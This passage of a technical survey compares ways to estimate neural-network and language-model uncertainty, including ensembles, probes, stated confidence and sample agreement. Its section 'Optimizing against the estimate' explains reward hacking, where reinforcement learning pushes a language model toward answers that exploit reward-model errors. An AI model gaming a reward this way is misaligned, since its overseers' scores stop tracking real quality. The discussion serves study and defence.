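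Luna's confidence was especially misleading when it judged whether a text was consistent with its source. At every level of confidence between 55% and 95%, it was right less than half the time. Across Luna and the four other small models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the model explained only 15%. A model's calibration on one task is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

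## Choosing between a trained report and analysis from outside

The choice between a trained report and an outside analysis depends on accuracy, the engineer's budget, and what the engineer has access to. The table lists what the main methods need.

| Method | Extra training | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained output or written confidence | Retraining the network | Weights, during training | A few numbers or words, or more if the model also writes an analysis |
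| Probe, or distance between features | Fitting a small add-on | Internal activations | Very little |
| Ensemble of M networks | M − 1 more networks | Training data and method | M − 1 more runs |
| Token probabilities | None | Probabilities of the output tokens | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | None | Outputs only | One full answer per extra sample |

Ensembles of large networks need a lot of storage as well as computation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten separate copies of a two-billion-weight model at about 90 GB, compared with 9.34 GB for one shared network with ten output layers. But the ten outputs of the shared network use the same features, so they cannot disagree about information that the features have lost.

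Methods that learn from recorded right and wrong answers, including trained reports, probes and error predictors, have trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Ensembles and distance scores don't need recorded errors. A distance score measures how far an input is from the training data, so it rises for unfamiliar inputs as long as the features preserve what is new about them.

An outside analysis is easier to check during development, because an engineer can compare several estimates on the same answers. Training a model to report its uncertainty can also change its answers, so both the reports and the answers need retesting. Once the system is in use, though, a written percentage has the advantage that anyone who keeps a record of the answers can check it without access to the model.

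### Ensembles and single networks

Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard. In several benchmarks, ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This apparent lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) also warns that training members with different starting weights and data order does not always make their predictions differ enough.

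Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested whether a single network could replace an ensemble. They studied SmolVLA, a policy, which here means a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran its training demonstrations through the finished policy and stored the resulting features. They then measured the uncertainty of a new situation as the Gaussian-process variance given those features. This is the variance due to ignorance in the smooth-function models, with features in place of raw inputs. The method needs no labels and leaves the policy unchanged.

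They compared this score with two measures, VFD and GU, of how much a pair of separately trained policies disagree, on ten simulated household tasks. In one test, they used each score to choose which new demonstrations to request for further training.

| Test | Single policy | Two policies, VFD | Two policies, GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
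| Success rate after 75 requests for demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| GPU minutes to score 500 starting situations | 0.8 | 38.8 | 13.8 |

Choosing demonstrations at random gave a success rate of 54.7%. With three training runs per method, the differences between the scores are too small to rank the methods, but the saving in computation is clear.

The correlations mostly reflect which tasks the training data covered. Counting each task's demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.82. Within a task, the scores poorly predicted which starting situations would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the single-policy score and 0.55 for VFD. A second single-policy score, computed from features closer to the action output, reached 0.61. About 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which a score based on that situation cannot predict.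 A larger ensemble might have done better than a pair.

This score is an outside analysis, so the experiment shows that such analysis can take little compute. Trained reports have a mixed record against ensembles. Pair prediction estimated its own error much better than an ensemble did, but evidential regression did worse than ensembles in the 2026 benchmark.

### Private information about errors

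A network might have information about its own errors that nobody could get by studying a different network. Researchers test for this by training two predictors of the network's errors, one built from that network and one from another.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the predictors could see the answers they were judging, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the predictors saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

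Accuracy is a weak measure here because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about 78% accurate. But Xiao and colleagues found similar results with other models and without fine-tuning.

Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B predicted its own errors better when trained on the answer records of eight models, including its own, than when trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835). When they moved the eight-model version from MMLU to TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new dataset lowered this to 0.031. Its AUROC was 0.896 both before and after, so its ranking had carried over even though its confidence values had not.

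Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a small amount of private information that such tests can miss. They fitted linear probes to activations from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, taken at the end of each question, before any answer. Each probe used activations from either a target model or another model to predict whether the target would answer correctly. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no general advantage.

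The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could have hidden an advantage. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. Even if model B's activations contained nothing specific to model A, a probe that used them to predict perfectly whether B would be right would also predict A's result correctly about 80% of the time.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on the questions that only one of the two models got right. On these questions, B's result is always the opposite of A's, so using B's result as a stand-in for A's fails every time. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of B's result.

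On these questions, the probe trained on the target's own activations did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. It closed about 5% of the gap between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score, with most increases in AUROC between 0.015 and 0.035. It had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem.

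The test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that B will succeed now pushes it towards the wrong prediction. The result is good evidence that private information exists, but it overstates how useful that information is in practice. An engineer does not know in advance which questions two models will disagree on, and across all questions the advantage mostly disappears. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise found that two models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

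The model's private information is also no reason to prefer a trained report to a probe, since a probe can read the same activations. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, checked its answers and then answered again. During the check, it approved 68% of its wrong answers. Among the wrong answers it changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities together gave 0.475, no better than chance. Further training might bring more of this information into the model's report.

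### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence is better than token probability, partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect with five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt that came before the answer when they measured its token probability.

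| Measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

A chat model given only a question may start its reply with a full sentence, which would make even a well-known answer unlikely as the next word. Consistent with this, asking for a short guess brought the two measures almost level on AUROC. Switching between the two prompts in the table changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

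Results from single prompts need some caution. Kumaran and colleagues found nearly equal AUROC for stated confidence and token probability (0.74 and 0.76), but better calibration for stated confidence (an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20). In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also varied by language in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), where stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability on exam questions in African languages (0.561 against 0.429) but about the same ECE in English.

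Agreement among repeated answers can be measured without access to probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence on 17 tasks, using three open models that write long reasoning before they answer. Agreement was the share of samples with the most common answer, and the combined score was the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives AUROC.

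| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A score combining stated confidence and agreement between samples did better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. Stated confidence scored higher than agreement on average, but with eight samples agreement was clearly better on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and competition mathematics (0.900 against 0.817).

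Agreement between repeated answers fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats its mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, sampled three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Stated confidence had a much higher AUROC than agreement for both models, though the figures are imprecise because there were so few errors.

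In all these experiments, the models stated their confidence in response to a prompt. Training can improve this stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's stated confidence ranked answers better than a separate classifier did, especially on unfamiliar tasks. That experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of a trained report with an outside analysis, and it used a model with only 7 billion weights.

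### Confidence in a model's own answers

A language model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models MMLU questions with a proposed answer. They placed the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's turn, then measured the model's confidence that the answer was right.

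Confidence was higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured as the probability of "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

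Changing the prompt this way takes little effort and no retraining. However, the models judged all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would have improved its calibration in this test. The gain could be smaller for the answers a model would actually choose, because most of those may be right.

Asking a model to check its own answer also has uneven results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared such checks with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard science questions, checking had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for log-probability. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions about common misconceptions, checking did worse, with an AUROC of 0.494 compared with 0.614.

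### Where stated confidence comes from

A model can learn from its training text how people express confidence without learning when confidence is justified. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for signs of this in models whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request to state confidence and the model's reply.

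They then estimated each text's influence from gradients, which describe how a small training step would change the model. A text counts as influential if training on it would change the model in much the same direction as training on the test question, answer and confidence. Their final measure is the number of pairs in which the text on the subject had more influence, divided by the number in which the text about confidence did.

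Texts on the subject had more influence in about 59% of pairs for OLMo2-7B (a ratio of 1.42) and about 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B (0.78). Xia and colleagues conclude that the larger model may partly imitate the language of confidence.

The evidence for this is indirect, because similar gradients do not prove that removing a text would change the model's confidence. The ratios also barely changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratio depends more on the question, answer and prompt than on the stated confidence. If imitation is a problem, rewarding accurate confidence should help more than training on further examples of confident or cautious writing, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right.

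### Optimizing against the estimate

Uncertainty is harder to estimate well when a search chooses the inputs or answers, because the search tends to select those the network rates too highly. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans are equally good, and a network scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top score will be about 3.2 too high.

When a search looks for candidates that a network scores highly, an uncertainty estimate that rises where errors are large can expose candidates whose scores are wrong. But if the search also rewards low uncertainty, it will tend to find candidates for which both the score and the uncertainty are wrong. This happens most easily when one output serves as both, as when a classifier's probability of "good" is also its confidence, because anything that raises the score also raises the confidence. A separate estimate makes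 it harder, because the score and the estimate must both be wrong for the same candidate. It helps less if the two fail on the same inputs, which is likely when they are outputs of one network and share most of their layers.

A practical example is the reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes how this can push the language model towards unfamiliar answers that score well without being better. One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

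| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploits errors in two models | 1.5, 1.4, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| Exploits an error in all three | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both cautious rules select the sound answer over the second one, but no rule detects the shared error. The experiments reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) fit this pattern. Cautious rules substantially reduced the exploitation of reward models, especially when the preference data were noisy. Ensembles held up better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. In a 2022 study of ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that disagreement was only weakly related to error.

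Some reward models are instead trained to output the variance of their score. *RewardUQ* (2026) classifies this variance as aleatoric because it reflects noise in people's preferences. It therefore won't necessarily rise for unfamiliar answers produced during reinforcement learning.

The same problem occurs when an agent plans with a learned model of its surroundings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent will seek out actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. If the models in an ensemble disagree, the agent can plan more cautiously, simulate fewer steps ahead or collect real data.

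On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to fool ordinary image classifiers, DDU's feature density detected unfamiliar images better than softmax entropy did, but still not well. The photographs were not chosen to fool feature density, however. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could defeat ten detectors of adversarial inputs by taking the detector into account when searching for those inputs. The ten included detectors based on dropout sampling and feature density.

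Outside estimates therefore seem more reliable than trained reports when the search targets only the answer, but they lose much of that advantage when the search also targets the estimate. None of these experiments tested both under the same search, so the size of the difference is unknown. It is safer to keep the estimate out of the search and use it afterwards to decide which results a person should check. Retrying until a result passes would turn the check into a target again. Searching less also helps. With 10 candidate plans instead of 1,000, the top score would be only about 1.5 too high on average.

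### Three worked choices

Suppose a factory sensor uses a small network to predict a machine's temperature from 20 measurements. The network takes 20 kB, and the chip has 64 kB free. An ensemble of five would need 100 kB, which does not fit. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training by its number of members, but for a network this small the added computation is minor. The engineer can train the ensemble in the laboratory and use it as a standard for judging a single network.

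That single network could have a trained variance output to estimate noise and a distance score to flag unusual readings, since distances between 20 meaningful measurements are informative. It need not perform worse than an ensemble, because a single-network method beat ensembles on similar data in the 2026 benchmark. With 128 kB free, the full ensemble would fit and be simpler to build, because it needs no special loss. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists variants that need fewer resources, including batch, masked and packed ensembles.

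The second case is a robot policy whose owner can read its activations but cannot retrain it, which rules out a trained report. If the owner has the training demonstrations, the method of Keller and colleagues is a good choice. Fitting it to about 1,500 starting observations took well under a second on a GPU once the features were available. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the robot's position can show which input is unfamiliar. The instruction score detected strong rewording of an instruction with an AUROC of 1.00, while the camera scores stayed at 0.50.

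The robot might still carry out a reworded instruction correctly, so the owner should use trials that record success and failure to set the threshold for asking for help. Without the demonstrations, the owner could train a probe on those trials, but the probe might miss kinds of failure that did not occur in them.

For a language model, the choice depends mainly on access to the model. A company that trains its own model on questions with checkable answers can train the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, then fit a probe to the finished model. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence does, the stated confidence is leaving out information that is present in the model.

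A customer who sees only a model's text can ask for two independent answers, each with a stated confidence, and average agreement and confidence into a combined score. Suppose the stated confidences are 60% and 80%. If the answers match, agreement is 100% and the average confidence is 70%, so the combined score is 85%. If they differ, agreement is 50%, and choosing the answer with 80% confidence gives a combined score of 65%.

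These scores rank answers but are not yet probabilities. The customer can check a few hundred answers to the kind of question that matters and record how often the answers in each score range are right. If answers scoring around 85% are right 70% of the time, the system should display 70%. The customer needs to repeat this check for each language and after every model change.
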